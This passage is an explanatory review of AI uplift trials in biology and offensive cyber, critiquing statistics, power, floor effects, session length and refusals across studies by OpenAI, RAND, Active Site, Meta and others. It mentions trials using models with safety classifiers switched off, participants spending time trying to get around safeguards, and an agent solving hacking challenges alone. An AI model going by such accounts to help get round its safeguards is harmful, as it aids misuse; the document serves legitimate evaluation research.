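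OpenAI also added up how many tasks each person completed at or above the threshold. With a threshold of 7 or 8, experts completed more tasks with the model, but the "moderately large" effect was not significant. Thresholds of 9 and 10 were useless because so few people reached them on most tasks.

There were at least two reasonable ways to give each expert a single overall score. The difference in average accuracy was apparently significant without correction, but the difference in the number of high-scoring tasks was not. This may be partly because counting tasks above a threshold discards information, and OpenAI may also have corrected the second test. Even so, anyone choosing a measure after seeing the results could pick the one that gave the answer they wanted.

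OpenAI kept using pass marks for a later model. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reported pass rates for experts and novices who had the internet, GPT-4o, or a version of GPT-4o that did not refuse. Pass rates are easy to read, but they require larger groups.

### What a single outcome fixed beforehand would have settled

OpenAI used one of the strictest available guards against false positives, though it recognized that its statistics did not suit the study's purpose. It wanted the study to serve as a tripwire, an early warning that a model might be increasing access to dangerous information. Standard methods mostly guard against false positives, but OpenAI wrote that false negatives could be much worse here because they make the tripwire less reliable.

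Vaccaro and colleagues later warned that Bonferroni correction can hide real risks, and recommended that researchers publish raw and corrected p-values together, with effect sizes and confidence intervals. That would have improved OpenAI's write-up, where readers learn only from a footnote that the correction changed the result. But publishing both p-values doesn't settle which one readers should rely on.

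A preregistered primary outcome would have prevented most of that argument. Before the first session, OpenAI could have publicly committed to judging GPT-4 by each expert's average accuracy over the five tasks, in one test at the 5% level. If the footnote refers to the experts, the same scores would then have produced a statistically significant finding of uplift, and nobody could have claimed that the test was chosen to fit the data. If the result had not been significant, Marcus could still have complained about the sample size, but not about the correction.

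*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends using one primary outcome, or one composite with weights fixed in advance, and reporting both analyses if the outcome is later changed. Even a preregistered positive result, though, might have missed the guidelines' 0.005 significance threshold.

OpenAI could have kept its other measures. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues that uplift studies should collect many well-defined measurements along the way rather than aim for a single go-or-no-go answer. Scores for each task can show where a model helps, and researchers can report them descriptively without requiring each to pass a significance test. But a study meant to act as a tripwire needs a rule for which results trigger it.

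That rule could also have reflected that false negatives do more harm than false positives. If OpenAI had accepted a 20% chance of a false positive in its one test, 25 experts per arm would have given it 80% power to detect an effect of about half a standard deviation. A positive result could then have led to a larger trial. Marcus asked for a similar follow-up, with more experts and a single preregistered test.

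Preregistration would not have made the estimate more precise or shown whether a gain of 0.88 points on a written test makes an attack more likely. But OpenAI did release data from the study, the only one of the nine evaluations in a table by Vaccaro and colleagues to do so. Outsiders can therefore check how much the result depends on the choice of statistical test, though they can no longer choose a test without knowing the results.

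## Too few successes to compare in the laboratory trials

Active Site's laboratory trial avoided the main weaknesses of the RAND and OpenAI studies. Its 153 participants worked alone, so it had far more independent results than RAND's 12, and the researchers named one primary outcome before the first session, which OpenAI had not done. But the outcome was so hard to achieve that only nine participants did, four with AI models and five without, which is too few to show whether the models helped.

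### How the trial worked

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that ran from June to August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They came to the laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

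An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to the model arm and 76 to the internet arm. People in the model arm could use all the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests switched off. In the internet arm, filters blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines. Four people in that arm later admitted using AI once or occasionally, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

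Participants had five tasks, all with low-risk materials. The first was a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid (pipetting). The next three, the core tasks, were keeping human cells alive and growing (cell culture), joining pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. The fifth was measuring an amount of RNA. Together, the tasks resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants got a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions on how to reach it. They could try as often as they liked.

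Participants knew which arm they were in, but the staff who tested their samples did not. Two couriers collected the samples and shuffled those from different arms together before testing. The primary outcome was success on all three core tasks.

| Task | Model arm (77 people) | Internet arm (76 people) | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 63 (82%) | 59 (78%) | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 | 0.33 |
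| Cell culture | 53 (69%) | 42 (55%) | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 12 (16%) | 14 (18%) | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 | 0.75 |
| Virus production | 14 (18%) | 9 (12%) | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 | 0.19 |
| RNA measurement | 8 (10%) | 5 (7%) | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 | 0.29 |
| **All three core tasks** | **4 (5.2%)** | **5 (6.6%)** | **0.79** | **0.24 to 2.62** | **0.759** |

The p-values are one-sided, which is why the primary outcome, where the model arm did slightly worse, has one as high as 0.759.

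The best evidence of uplift on a single task is for cell culture, where 68.8% of the model arm succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet arm. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the p-value fell from 0.059 to 0.025. Dropping people after random assignment can bias a comparison, because the models may affect who stays. That probably did not happen here, since the arms lost almost the same number of people (13 and 12). But the result became statistically significant even though the risk ratio rose only from 1.25 to 1.28.

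Hong and colleagues did not correct for having four secondary outcomes because, they argued, each task involves a different skill. A Bonferroni correction would have lowered the threshold to 0.0125, and neither p-value would have met it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists over-interpretation of fragile or marginal results among the threats to a trial's conclusions, and a result that depends on which participants the analysis includes is fragile. The models still seem more likely than not to have helped people keep cells alive.

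### Nine finishers

On the primary outcome, the model arm did slightly worse than the internet arm, so the result is nominally negative, but the difference is only one person. The risk ratio was 0.79. It would have been 0.99 if one more participant in the model arm had finished, 1.18 with two more, and 1.38 with three more. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, also says that "one or two lucky participants can swing the result".

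With five successes in the internet arm, the model arm would have needed 13 (a risk ratio of about 2.6) for a significant result.

The finishers were probably unusually capable. If success at molecular cloning had been unrelated to success at virus production, about two people in each arm would have passed both. Five and four did, so people who were good at one task seem to have been more likely to be good at the other. A comparison of finishers therefore depends heavily on which arm the few most capable novices happened to join.

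### The floor effect

A floor effect occurs when a task is so hard that nearly everyone fails and the outcome does not show differences in ability. In this trial, a participant who failed at the last step of molecular cloning counted the same as one who never started.

The planners had expected the task to be easier. From pilot work, they assumed that 18.8% of the internet arm and 40.4% of the model arm would complete the core tasks. With about 75 people per arm, that would have meant roughly 14 finishers against 30, giving the trial 90% power to detect the difference.

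The researchers' assumption about the internet arm's success rate was close for cell culture (53% assumed, 55% observed) but far too high for the other two core tasks. They assumed that 58.5% would succeed at molecular cloning, and 18% did. For virus production, they assumed 42%, and 12% succeeded, even after the researchers lowered the pass mark to a fifth of its original level because participants had received too little material to reach it. They made this change after the trial ended but before they knew who was in which arm.

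Outside forecasters also overestimated the success rates, with median predictions of 12% for the internet arm and 27% for the model arm. At those rates, the trial would still have had roughly 70% power.

Low success rates make it hard to detect proportional improvements, but can make it easy to detect a new ability. If nobody in the internet arm had finished, five finishers in the model arm would have been enough for a significant result (p = 0.03). The trial was therefore reasonably well suited to detecting whether models let people do something they otherwise couldn't, but poorly suited to detecting a doubling in the number who succeeded when some could already do so without a model.

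### What the power calculation can and cannot say

After the trial, Hong and colleagues recalculated its power using the internet arm's real success rate. They found about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3.

Odds are successes divided by failures. Five people in the internet arm finished and 71 did not, so the odds were 5 to 71, or about 0.07. An odds ratio of 2 doubles that to 0.14, and an odds ratio of 3 triples it to 0.21.

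| True effect | Success rate with models | Expected finishers among 77 | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6% | 5 | 1.0 |
| Odds ratio of 2 | 12.3% | 9 or 10 | 1.9 |
| Odds ratio of 3 | 17.4% | 13 | 2.7 |

Even these power figures seem too high. The trial used Fisher's exact test, which is conservative when successes are few, and an exact calculation for that test gives about 24% and 59%. If half the internet arm could complete a task, an odds ratio of 2 would raise the success rate from 50% to 67%, and the same test on the same number of people would detect that increase about 60% of the time.

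Statisticians are often suspicious of power calculations done after the results are in, with good reason. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, criticize "observed power", which is the probability that a study would reach significance if the true effect equaled the effect it found. Observed power depends entirely on the p-value. For a simple one-sided test, a p-value of exactly 0.05 always gives an observed power of 50%, and larger p-values always give less. Active Site's p-value of 0.759 corresponds to an observed power of about 1%, which only restates that the result was far from significant.

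The calculation by Hong and colleagues is not circular in this way, because they took the success rate without models from the data but chose the effects of 2 and 3 themselves. They would have got the same answer if 14 people in the model arm had finished. But the success rate without models is uncertain. Five successes in 76 are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 14%, and the power would be quite different at either end.

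Hoenig and Heisey's second objection does apply to some uses of these figures. They show that higher power can make a nonsignificant result weaker evidence of no effect. This is a problem for arguing that, because the trial had 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3 and found no significant effect, it gives fairly good evidence that the true effect is smaller. Suppose two experiments of the same size find the same effect and neither reaches significance, but the first has less noisy data. The first has more power, so by that argument it is better evidence that there is no effect. Yet its p-value is lower, which makes it better evidence that there is an effect.

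They advise using the confidence interval to judge which effects the data support, and keeping power calculations for planning. On that view, the power figures of 36% and 73% help explain why the trial had little chance of settling the matter, and they are useful for designing the next one, but they add no evidence about what the models did beyond the interval of 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% of the internet arm succeeded, a new trial would need more than 600 people to have 80% power to detect an odds ratio of 2.

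### Milestones and steps

Before the trial, the researchers planned for partial success by setting a milestone for each task, such as getting cells through the first of three rounds of growth.

| Task | Reached milestone, model arm | Reached milestone, internet arm | Risk ratio | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 75.3% | 64.5% | 1.17 | 0.10 |
| Molecular cloning | 28.6% | 23.7% | 1.21 | 0.31 |
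| Virus production | 13.0% | 13.2% | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| RNA measurement | 18.2% | 9.2% | 1.97 | 0.08 |

The milestones helped less than they might have because most came late in the task. The one for virus production was no easier than the final test. In the model arm, ten people reached that milestone and 14 passed the final test.

For a finer measure, Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, beginning with simply starting the task. More people in the model arm completed 21 of them. The exception was the last step of molecular cloning. (Active Site's own summary counts 16 of 17, apparently because it divides the tasks differently.)

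This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the steps are even less independent than the five tasks in OpenAI's study. Nobody can complete the fourth step of a task without completing the third, so an arm that leads early tends to keep its lead. Ordinal regression summarizes the results better because it uses how far each person got and counts each person once per task. The researchers used a Bayesian version, which starts from a broad range of plausible effects and updates it with the data. Depending on the task, it gave a probability of 81% to 96% that the models helped people get further.

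Some of the recorded progress was not real. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the laboratory notebooks for the molecular cloning task. The trial had recorded 56 people in the model arm as requesting the correct materials, but many had requested both correct and incorrect sets and then used the incorrect ones. Only 29 made a final attempt that could have worked, partly because the models had given bad advice. The comparison at that step still holds if the count for the internet arm was inflated to the same degree, but the step measured willingness to order materials as well as knowledge of which ones to order.

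The models also seem to have saved time. In cell culture, participants in the model arm succeeded about six days sooner on average (p = 0.02) and typically needed three attempts instead of four. Part of the six-day gap reflects the difference in success rates, because the calculation counts people who never succeeded as having taken the whole trial.

Participants also had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so an arm with more successes in the first task had more people who could try the second. If everyone who produced the virus had first passed cell culture, the success rates among participants who could attempt it were 14 of 53 with models and 9 of 42 without, a ratio of 1.23, compared with 1.54 for the full arms. About half of the apparent uplift in virus production would then reflect uplift already counted in cell culture.

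### Pooling the five tasks

Nine people completed the core sequence, but participants succeeded at individual tasks 279 times, 150 in the model arm and 129 in the internet arm. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model to the results of all five tasks together.

The statistical model allows the effect of AI to differ between tasks but assumes that the effects are related, so the fewer successes a task has, the more its estimate moves towards the overall pattern. The model also allows for some participants being more skilled than others at every task.

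The estimated risk ratio for completing the three core tasks was 1.32 (95% credible interval 0.69 to 2.35). For a "typical" task of this kind that the trial had not included, the estimate was 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the ratio is above 1.

By coincidence, 2.62 is also the upper end of the confidence interval for the primary outcome, so the two intervals are easy to confuse. The confidence interval, 0.24 to 2.62, is for finishing all three core tasks and is based on only nine finishers. The credible interval, 0.74 to 2.62, is for success on one hypothetical task and is based on all five real tasks. Active Site's summary has a similar problem. It gives a best estimate of between 0.69 and 2.4 for the uplift, which is the range from the pooled analysis, right after the raw success rates for the core tasks, whose interval is much wider.

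Pooling is useful here because it uses information that the primary outcome leaves out, and it changes the best estimate for the core sequence from slightly harmful to moderately helpful. The researchers compared four versions of the statistical model and chose between them by how well each predicted data not used to fit it. The pooled estimate was similar in all four. This makes it less likely that they picked an analysis because it gave a favorable result.

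The pooled estimate can't replace the missing successes, though. Pipetting and cell culture, the two easiest tasks, supplied 217 of the 279 successes. The analysis's conclusions about the core sequence therefore depend on how far help with easy tasks carries over to hard ones, and the models' failure to increase the success rate in molecular cloning is a reason to doubt that it does. Five tasks also provide little evidence of how much the effect varies from task to task, so the range for a new task depends partly on the analysis's assumptions.

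An estimate for one task also doesn't apply to a whole project. If models raised success by a factor of 1.42 on each of three unrelated tasks, they would raise the chance of completing all three by a factor of about 2.9. An attacker who has to complete many steps in a row could in principle benefit by much more than the "typical" figure, or not at all if one step is still impossible with a model's help.

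### What forecasters made of it

The Forecasting Research Institute had asked 77 people to predict the trial's results. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 30 were superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate forecasts), 30 were biosecurity experts and 17 were virologists.

| | Internet arm | Model arm |
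|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists, median | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters, median | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of them learned the results and answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

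This was a sensible reaction, but mainly because so few people finished. The forecasters expected models to multiply the success rate by about 2.25, which is within the trial's confidence interval. But the trial contradicts their absolute numbers. Four finishers out of 77 are compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 13%, well below the 27% they predicted for the model arm. A trial with a floor effect can leave it unclear how much models help and still give good evidence that novices rarely succeed in eight weeks, even with them.

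Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, made a similar case in an article for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. He valued the result partly because it established how capable novices are, which experts had disagreed about. He argued that knowing this will make it easier to interpret a later trial that finds an uplift of, say, 15 percentage points.

The forecasters expected little change in the near future. They predicted that if someone repeated the trial with newer models, 7% of the model arm would finish in 2026 and 11% in 2030. If they are right, a repeat of the same size would again have very few successes and would usually find no significant difference.

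### The Los Alamos pilot

In the pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, by contrast, the task was too easy for the participants without a model. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes ten employees with no laboratory experience who tried to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein, which takes about three days. Five had only the internet, and the other five also had ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. Each person could make two attempts.

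On the first attempt, three of the five people in the ChatGPT group completed all three days, compared with one of the five in the internet group. After two attempts, the totals were four and three. A chemical test confirmed the protein in samples from three people in the ChatGPT group and two in the internet group. The risk ratio is 3.0, 1.3 or 1.5, depending on the count used. None of these is strong evidence of a difference. Chance alone would produce a lead of at least three to one about a quarter of the time, and with one success in the internet group, all five people in the ChatGPT group would have had to succeed for the result to be statistically significant.

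Experts also helped anyone in either group who got stuck. This let the researchers watch participants attempt every stage, but it would tend to shrink any difference between the groups.

Uplift can't show if the control group succeeds anyway, so *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends tasks with high "resolution", meaning that very few people, or none, can complete them without AI. By that definition, Active Site's core sequence had excellent resolution, since only 6.6% of the internet arm completed it. It still didn't separate the arms, because nearly everyone with a model failed too. A useful task has to be hard without a model but possible with one, and knowing in advance that a task meets both conditions requires some knowledge of the uplift the trial is supposed to measure.

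The pilot paper goes further and argues for "description over power". It recommends many measurements over a single yes-or-no answer, and says that formal hypothesis testing does not make sense for uplift studies because people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and success is too hard to measure. It proposes recording participants' mistakes and treating observations of how people used the model as a main outcome.

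The case for observing participants closely is strong. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), an outside commentary on the pilot, treats the failures the pilot uncovered as more important than its success rates. Watching a few dozen novices attempt molecular cloning before the Active Site trial might have shown researchers how hard the task was.

The case against hypothesis testing is weaker. Differences between people are a reason to recruit more of them, and random assignment is designed to deal with those differences. Developers do face yes-or-no decisions, since their safety policies tie safeguards to whether a model provides significant uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues have those decisions in mind when they ask for 95% power to detect the smallest worrying effect. Their standard would be expensive to meet in a laboratory. Detecting a doubling of Active Site's 6.6% success rate with that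 much power would take about 440 people per arm, nearly six times the trial's actual size, and the trial cost $1.9 million. Much of that cost was fixed, so a larger trial would not cost six times as much, but it would still need the laboratory space and staff.

The pilot's rule for sample size is that if an attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, the model arm should have about 100 people, so that researchers can observe uplift that occurs about 1% of the time. It is not clear why the chance of giving up should match the frequency of uplift. Even if it did, 100 people would give only a 63% chance of seeing a one-in-100 event at least once.

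Researchers can combine describing with testing, as Active Site did. Rodriguez and colleagues later used its chat logs and notebooks to find out where people had gone wrong. The pilot's most useful proposal for avoiding floor effects is to divide a task into segments that everyone attempts, whether or not they completed the one before. In the Active Site trial, that would have meant giving healthy cells to everyone who had failed at cell culture, so that all 153 people could try to produce the virus. This would have shown whether models help with each part, though not how many novices can complete the whole sequence alone.

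## Short sessions and tasks that stop at a written plan

People in uplift trials work to a deadline, while a real attacker can take months. In OpenAI's GPT-4 study, sessions lasted up to five hours, and participants typically finished in a little over three. RAND allowed each person up to 80 hours for its planning exercise, and Active Site's laboratory sessions added up to 156 hours. OpenAI listed the time limit among its study's weaknesses, since malicious actors are unlikely to have one.

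If people need more than one session to get useful help from a model, a short trial will find no uplift even when the model could help. This probably affected at least one of the two trials Meta ran for its Llama 3 models in 2024. It does much less to explain the other null results.

### How a deadline can hide or exaggerate uplift

Suppose people with only the internet need 20 hours on average to complete a task, and anyone still working has the same chance of finishing in each hour. People who also have a model spend their first three hours learning to use it and recovering from its mistakes. After that, they work twice as fast as the internet-only group.

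| Session ends after | Internet arm succeeds | Model arm succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 14% | 0% |
| 6 hours | 26% | 26% |
| 20 hours | 63% | 82% |
| 100 hours | 99% | Over 99% |

The same model produces a negative result, an exact null, a clear improvement or almost no difference, depending on the deadline. Its benefit doesn't show in short sessions because the people using it haven't yet made up for their slow start. At 20 hours, the gap is large partly because the internet arm has run out of time. An attacker with 100 hours would almost certainly succeed with or without the model, so the 20-hour result would exaggerate what the model adds for them. The 20-hour result would be more relevant to an attacker who might lose interest, run out of money or get caught.

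*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* mentions that a trial could simply record whether each person has succeeded after a given time. Recording when each person succeeds is better because researchers can then compare the arms at every point up to the deadline, though they still can't see what would have happened afterward.

### Meta's trials for Llama 3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), by Grattafiori and colleagues at Meta, describes a trial in which teams of two had six hours to plan a fictitious biological or chemical attack. Some teams had no formal training, and others had some training and practical experience. The control teams had only the internet. The AI-assisted teams also had Llama 3, with web search, tools for running code and a preloaded library of hundreds of relevant scientific papers. That set-up was generous for the time, since GPT-4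 had no browsing or other tools in OpenAI's study.

Experts scored each plan on the stages of an attack, from acquiring the agent to delivering it. They considered scientific accuracy, detail, and the chances of avoiding detection and of success. Meta found no significant uplift overall, for either of the two model sizes, or in either the chemical or the biological scenarios. It concluded that releasing the models carried a low risk of making such attacks more likely.

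Other researchers can't do much with this result, because Meta didn't publish the number of teams, their scores or a confidence interval. It mentioned a power analysis showing that the sample was large enough, but didn't say what size of effect the sample could detect. It also didn't report whether teams used the full six hours, so we can't tell whether the deadline mattered.

Meta was much more open about its other trial, on hacking. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes how 62 Meta employees tried to take control of practice computers. Half were experts in offensive security, and the rest had technical backgrounds but no such expertise. Everyone spent an hour on one machine with a search engine, then an hour on another with the search engine and a version of Llama 3 without safeguards. Each attack had four phases: scanning the network, finding a weakness, exploiting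 it and gaining full control. A reviewer checked the participants' records to confirm which phases they had completed.

The novices completed 39 of a possible 124 phases (31%) with the model and 32 of 124 (26%) without it, a relative increase of 22% (p = 0.34). The experts completed 6% fewer phases with the model (p = 0.75).

An hour was evidently too short for the novices. None of them gained full control of a machine in either hour, although users of the hacking site mostly rated these machines in the easiest three of its ten difficulty categories. Small delays also matter more under such a tight limit. In one published exchange, Llama took 37 seconds to answer, and at that speed 30 answers would take more than 18 minutes. One participant reported letting the model finish instead of interrupting it, so that the observers would have its complete output.

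Another problem is that everyone used the model second. Half the participants started with each machine, which balanced any difference in difficulty between the two. But participants may have done better in the second hour because they had just practised, or worse because some sessions ran late and they had meetings to get to. This was a before-and-after comparison, whereas the other trials randomly assigned participants to separate arms.

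Wan and colleagues call the uplift "negligible" in the main text, but in the appendix they write that they can't tell whether the novices' improvement came from the model, chance or bias. The appendix is the better summary. The researchers also acknowledge that the study could detect only large effects.

About 71% of the novices said they had learned faster with the model, and as a group they reported a significant reduction in mental effort. These impressions barely correlated with how much faster people actually worked. But over several weeks, a tool that makes the work less tiring might keep someone from giving up, and an hour-long session can't test that.

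### Comparing the hours

Only two of the 100 participants in the GPT-4 study failed to finish within five hours, and most had well over an hour to spare. This is evidence that the deadline did not cut off many people who were still learning to use GPT-4, and that the experts' gain in accuracy did not come from internet users running out of time. It is weaker evidence that three hours was enough to do the work well, because people stop when they think an answer is good enough. Participants who spent 20 to 30 minutes on a task had less reason to check their answer than someone who planned to act on it.

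OpenAI suggested that its results may have looked more favourable to the model than RAND's partly because its sessions were much shorter. That would fit the example above, in which internet users catch up given enough time. But OpenAI also gave its experts a model that didn't refuse, and it used different tasks and scoring.

RAND's teams had plenty of time to read the scientific literature. One team with a model told Mouton and colleagues that a paper could supply 90% of what it needed. If a model mostly saves reading time, 80 hours per person may be long enough for the advantage to disappear. The drawbacks of using a model can also last beyond the first few hours. One team sometimes needed four or five attempts to get an answer, and another found that it had to fact-check more the longer it used the model.

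Active Site's participants attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions, or about 148 hours, which is enough time to get used to a chatbot. Hong and colleagues found that between the second and eighth weeks, people in the model arm became less convinced that the models were helping, while people in the internet arm became more convinced that models would have helped them. So there is no sign that participants came to see the models as more helpful with practice.

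Eight weeks may still have been too short for the laboratory work, and Hong and colleagues suggest that future trials might need to run longer so that more people can finish. With more time, the internet arm might have caught up on cell culture, where people with models succeeded sooner. The model arm, which led in the early steps of the harder tasks, might also have completed more of them.

The two longest trials both had null results, so giving people weeks with a model does not guarantee visible uplift. But either trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

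Newer hacking trials provide a better test. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial that RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The 157 participants had eight hours, and half had access to leading chatbots from 2025. The two groups mostly did not differ significantly in how many people completed a whole attack, and almost everyone failed the harder challenges. On the easiest challenge, access to AI raised the success rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for more technical participants.

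Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, though this difference wasn't significant either. If the difference is real, some of the 18-point gain may be due to the deadline, because more of the novices without AI might have succeeded with a second day. The models helped novices most with the first questions of each challenge. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave them some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue. If so, longer sessions could also increase the uplift, because novices who would have quit without AI would have more time to make progress.

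RAND then tried the same challenges with newer AI. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) used Claude Code, a programming agent that can run commands itself, with models available in April 2026. It solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts that required no real knowledge of hacking and stepped in only when a process got stuck. In at least one case, a model built on progress that an earlier model had left on the target, which may have made some of the runs easier.

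No novices took part in the retest, so it was not an uplift trial. But it rules out one explanation for why people in the original trial failed, that the challenges inherently took more than eight hours. Better AI that could act on its own made the extra time unnecessary.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, tested an agent of this kind with people. They matched 40 participants in pairs, mainly by their experience of penetration testing, which is authorized hacking to find security weaknesses. One member of each pair, chosen at random, got Claude Code running a DeepSeek model, and the other worked without AI. After eight hours, people with the agent scored an average of 65.95, compared with 26.75 for those without it. The member with the agent did better in 18 of the 20 pairs. Thirteen people with the agent found weaknesses in the internal network, compared with three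 without it.

| Trial | Time with the model | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | 1 hour | Carried out | Not significant |
| OpenAI | 5 hours allowed, about 3 used | Written | Not significant after correction |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, attack planning | 6 hours | Written | Not significant |
| Aguirre and colleagues | 8 hours | Carried out | Mostly not significant |
| Yu and colleagues | 8 hours | Carried out | Large, significant uplift |
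| Mouton and colleagues | Up to 80 hours per person | Written | Not significant |
| Hong and colleagues | 156 hours | Carried out | Not significant |

The trials with null results gave people between one and 156 hours, and the clearest uplift appeared within a single working day. A study of written biology tasks that gave people up to 13 hours also found uplift. The deadline is a good explanation for why no novice finished in Meta's hacking trial, and it may have affected Meta's planning trial, but it explains little of the GPT-4 result. The small number of teams in RAND's planning exercise and of finishers in Active Site's trial is a better explanation for those two results. The comparison is rough because the trials also differed in their models, tasks and participants. None of them randomly assigned people to longer or shorter sessions, which would test the effect of time directly.

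### Writing a plan and carrying it out

Participants in three of these trials only had to produce written work, so their scores measure whether a model helped them find and organize information. OpenAI cautions that information alone isn't enough to create a biological threat, and Mouton and colleagues expected carrying out an attack to be harder than planning one. Meta's experts did score each plan's chance of success, but they were judging a document.

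A model could fail to improve plans and still make an attack more likely to succeed. Suppose 20% of people can write a workable plan from internet sources, and 10% of those can carry it out, so 2% succeed overall. If a model doesn't improve the plans but helps people fix problems as they arise, and this raises the share who can carry out a workable plan from 10% to 20%, then 4% succeed overall. A trial that measured only the plans would show no uplift, however many people took part.

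This is plausible because the internet already supplies much of the written information. OpenAI's researchers were surprised by how easily participants found step-by-step methods and troubleshooting tips online. They thought a lack of access to laboratories and expertise was more likely to hold attackers back. A chatbot might still help someone who has the right instructions but can't work out why their attempt failed. In the Active Site trial, 60% of people in the model arm uploaded images for the models to analyse, a kind of help that is hard to test with a written plan.

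In one respect, a precise null result in the laboratory would rule out more than one in a planning trial. Active Site's participants had to find a method and make it work, so if models had been much better than the internet at supplying methods, the success rate should have risen, provided people could follow them. But Active Site supplied the equipment and materials and set the goals, so its results are weak evidence about whether models help people choose a weapon, obtain restricted materials or avoid detection. The planning trials did cover those steps to some extent.

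The need for practical skill may also limit how much written advice helps. Participants in both arms of Active Site's trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn techniques such as keeping cells free of contamination more easily from a demonstration than from text.

The gap between advice and action is smaller in hacking, because a model's text can be the command that carries out the attack. Meta's participants had to copy text between the chatbot and their own terminals, whereas the agent in the trial by Yu and colleagues could run commands directly, though it still benefited from human direction. Working alone for the same eight hours, the agent scored 76, above the average for people who used it, but it never got into the internal network. A biology novice with an equally capable agent would still have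 to do the laboratory work by hand, unless an automated laboratory could do it.

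## Refusals, little practice and tools left unused

In the hacking trial by Yu and colleagues, the agent working alone scored higher than the average person who used it. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a similar result on written biology tests in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave novices several leading models from 2025 and also tested models alone. On one set of molecular biology questions, models alone scored 49%, while novices using models scored 25%.

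An uplift trial measures the help people get from a model, which may be much less than the model could give. Luca Righetti, writing for METR, describes the result as a combination of the model's maximum capability and the participants' ability to use it. If much of the help goes unused, a trial can produce a null result for a model that would be dangerous if more skilled people used it.

### Refusals

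When RAND's model A refused requests, its users went back to the internet. One team told Mouton and colleagues that the model was "hard to even use as a research assistant". Model B discussed an attack more readily, but its safeguards still slowed people down and it gave useful answers in small pieces.

If refusals were the main reason for RAND's null result, the teams with the more willing model should have done better, but they scored lower on average. With only four teams per model, this is weak evidence, but it does not support the refusal explanation.

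In its GPT-4 study, OpenAI searched for typical refusal wording and found refusals in 30 conversations with the standard GPT-4 that students used (about 10%) and three with the unrestricted version that experts used (about 1%). OpenAI also used GPT-4 to classify the responses, and this second count found problems in 28 student responses and 17 expert responses. Both counts include technical errors such as dropped connections, so the true difference in refusals is uncertain.

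Refusals might explain why GPT-4 raised the students' accuracy by only 0.25 points, compared with 0.88 for the experts. But if refusals had only removed the help from one conversation in ten, a gain of 0.88 would have fallen to about 0.8. To reduce it to 0.25, they would have had to affect the most important questions or waste a lot of the students' time. Both are plausible, because a model is most likely to refuse the most dangerous questions, and OpenAI observed that students spent a "non-trivial amount of time" trying to get around the safeguards.

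The experts' version also differed in other ways. In one example, it listed 18 items where the standard version listed 10, and it more readily cited sources with links, some of them invented. Comparing the two versions therefore doesn't isolate the effect of refusals.

Safeguards seem to have been a smaller obstacle for the novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues. Among those with models, 89.6% gave no indication of difficulty getting past the safeguards. The abstract says they "reported little difficulty", which is too strong, because the researchers looked for signs of trouble in what participants had written, and someone could run into a refusal without mentioning it.

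### Missing tools and brief training

For security reasons, OpenAI tested GPT-4 without web browsing or data analysis, and acknowledged that these tools could have made it considerably more useful. Participants could still search the web themselves, so the lack of browsing probably slowed them down more than it limited the information they could find. They had no such easy substitute for the data analysis tool.

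Active Site's participants had no specialist biology systems. Hong and colleagues mention one released since the trial, Biomni Lab, which makes fewer errors in analysing genetic sequences and writing laboratory procedures. Righetti points out that other developers can take months to build useful tools on top of a new model. A trial held soon after a model's release will miss these tools.

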